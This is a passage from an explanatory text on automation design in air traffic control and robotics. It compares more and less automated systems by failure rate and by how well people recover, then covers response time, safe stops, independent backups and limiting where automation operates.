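The two systems are equally good at a failure rate of just under 2%. At 20%, the rate in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the less automated system is clearly better. At 0.1%, the more automated system is better, even though its controllers are twice as likely to leave a missed conflict unresolved. Therefore, even if more automation makes recovery worse in an experiment with frequent failures, it may still be the better choice when failures are rare.

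A busier controller raises the threshold if the extra workload affects only routine work. If a routine conflict costs 7 instead of 3 with the less automated system, $g$ rises to 6 and the threshold to 5.7%. In practice, heavy workload would probably also worsen recovery in both designs, so the designer has to measure $g$ and $\ell$ under the same load.

The example also treats $\ell$ as fixed, but people may recover less well as failures become rarer. Suppose that controllers using the more automated system never recover, while those using the less automated one still resolve 90% of missed conflicts. Then $\ell$ is 900 and the threshold falls to about 0.22%. Below that rate, the more automated system is better however poorly its controllers recover. Between 0.22% and 2%, the choice depends on how well they recover.

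To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.22%, a designer would need to test about 1,350 independent cases in a row without a failure. If the loss from an unresolved conflict were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 0.022%, and the designer would need about 13,500 such cases. Tests in clear weather and light traffic would still not establish the failure rate in a storm.

### When nobody can recover in time

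Some failures leave no time for a person to help, and a figure for average harm can hide them. A person can prevent the harm only by noticing the failure, understanding it and acting in time. If two aircraft will lose their required separation in 60 seconds, a controller who takes 12 seconds longer to respond may still prevent it, but probably not if they will lose it in 15 seconds. A designer should therefore compare the time available with the slowest responses at a realistic workload, not with the average response.

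If people cannot reliably respond in time, the system needs another way to prevent harm, such as a safe stop for some machines. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, people who controlled a robot entirely by hand reached all 80 goals. With the most automated of the four options, the robot failed to reach 15 of 80. Many of the failures with the more automated options happened because small errors in the robot's map accumulated until the robot was lost, and the system had no way to recover.

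Such a robot could stop when its position estimate becomes too uncertain, but only if it can detect that uncertainty and is somewhere it can safely stand still. The robotaxis stuck at junctions in San Francisco had stopped where it was not safe to do so, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

A machine that must keep running needs a backup. Suppose a conflict detector misses 2% of conflicts and a second detector does the same. If their misses are independent, both miss the same conflict only 0.04% of the time. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as a faulty radar that feeds both, that figure rises to about 0.23%, almost six times as high. The backup should therefore use different sensors and a different method where possible. It must also be able to act by itself, because a second alarm doesn't give an overloaded operator more time to respond.

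Handing control to a person works as a backup only if that person can do the job at that moment. In 2009, the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and soon handed control to the crew. The aircraft stalled and crashed. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. Guidelines now recommend that pilots practise manual flying regularly. Practice helps when the crew has time to respond, but two seconds is too short even for a well-practised crew.

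If neither a safe stop nor a backup is available, the designer can narrow the range of conditions in which the automation operates. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* suggests reducing the automation of the weak part of a task until that part improves, which for this robot would often mean letting a person handle the navigation. If a few difficult conditions account for a tenth of cases but nine-tenths of the failures, excluding them reduces a failure rate of 2% to about 0.22%. The more automated system in the example was better even without any recovery when its failure rate was below roughly that level.

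People then have to handle the excluded tenth, and fog or a storm could cause a surge of requests like the one during the San Francisco power cut. The automation also has to detect that it is leaving its permitted range while there is still time to stop or hand over. For example, a robot that may drive by itself only in good visibility needs a reliable way to measure visibility, or it will keep driving by itself in fog.
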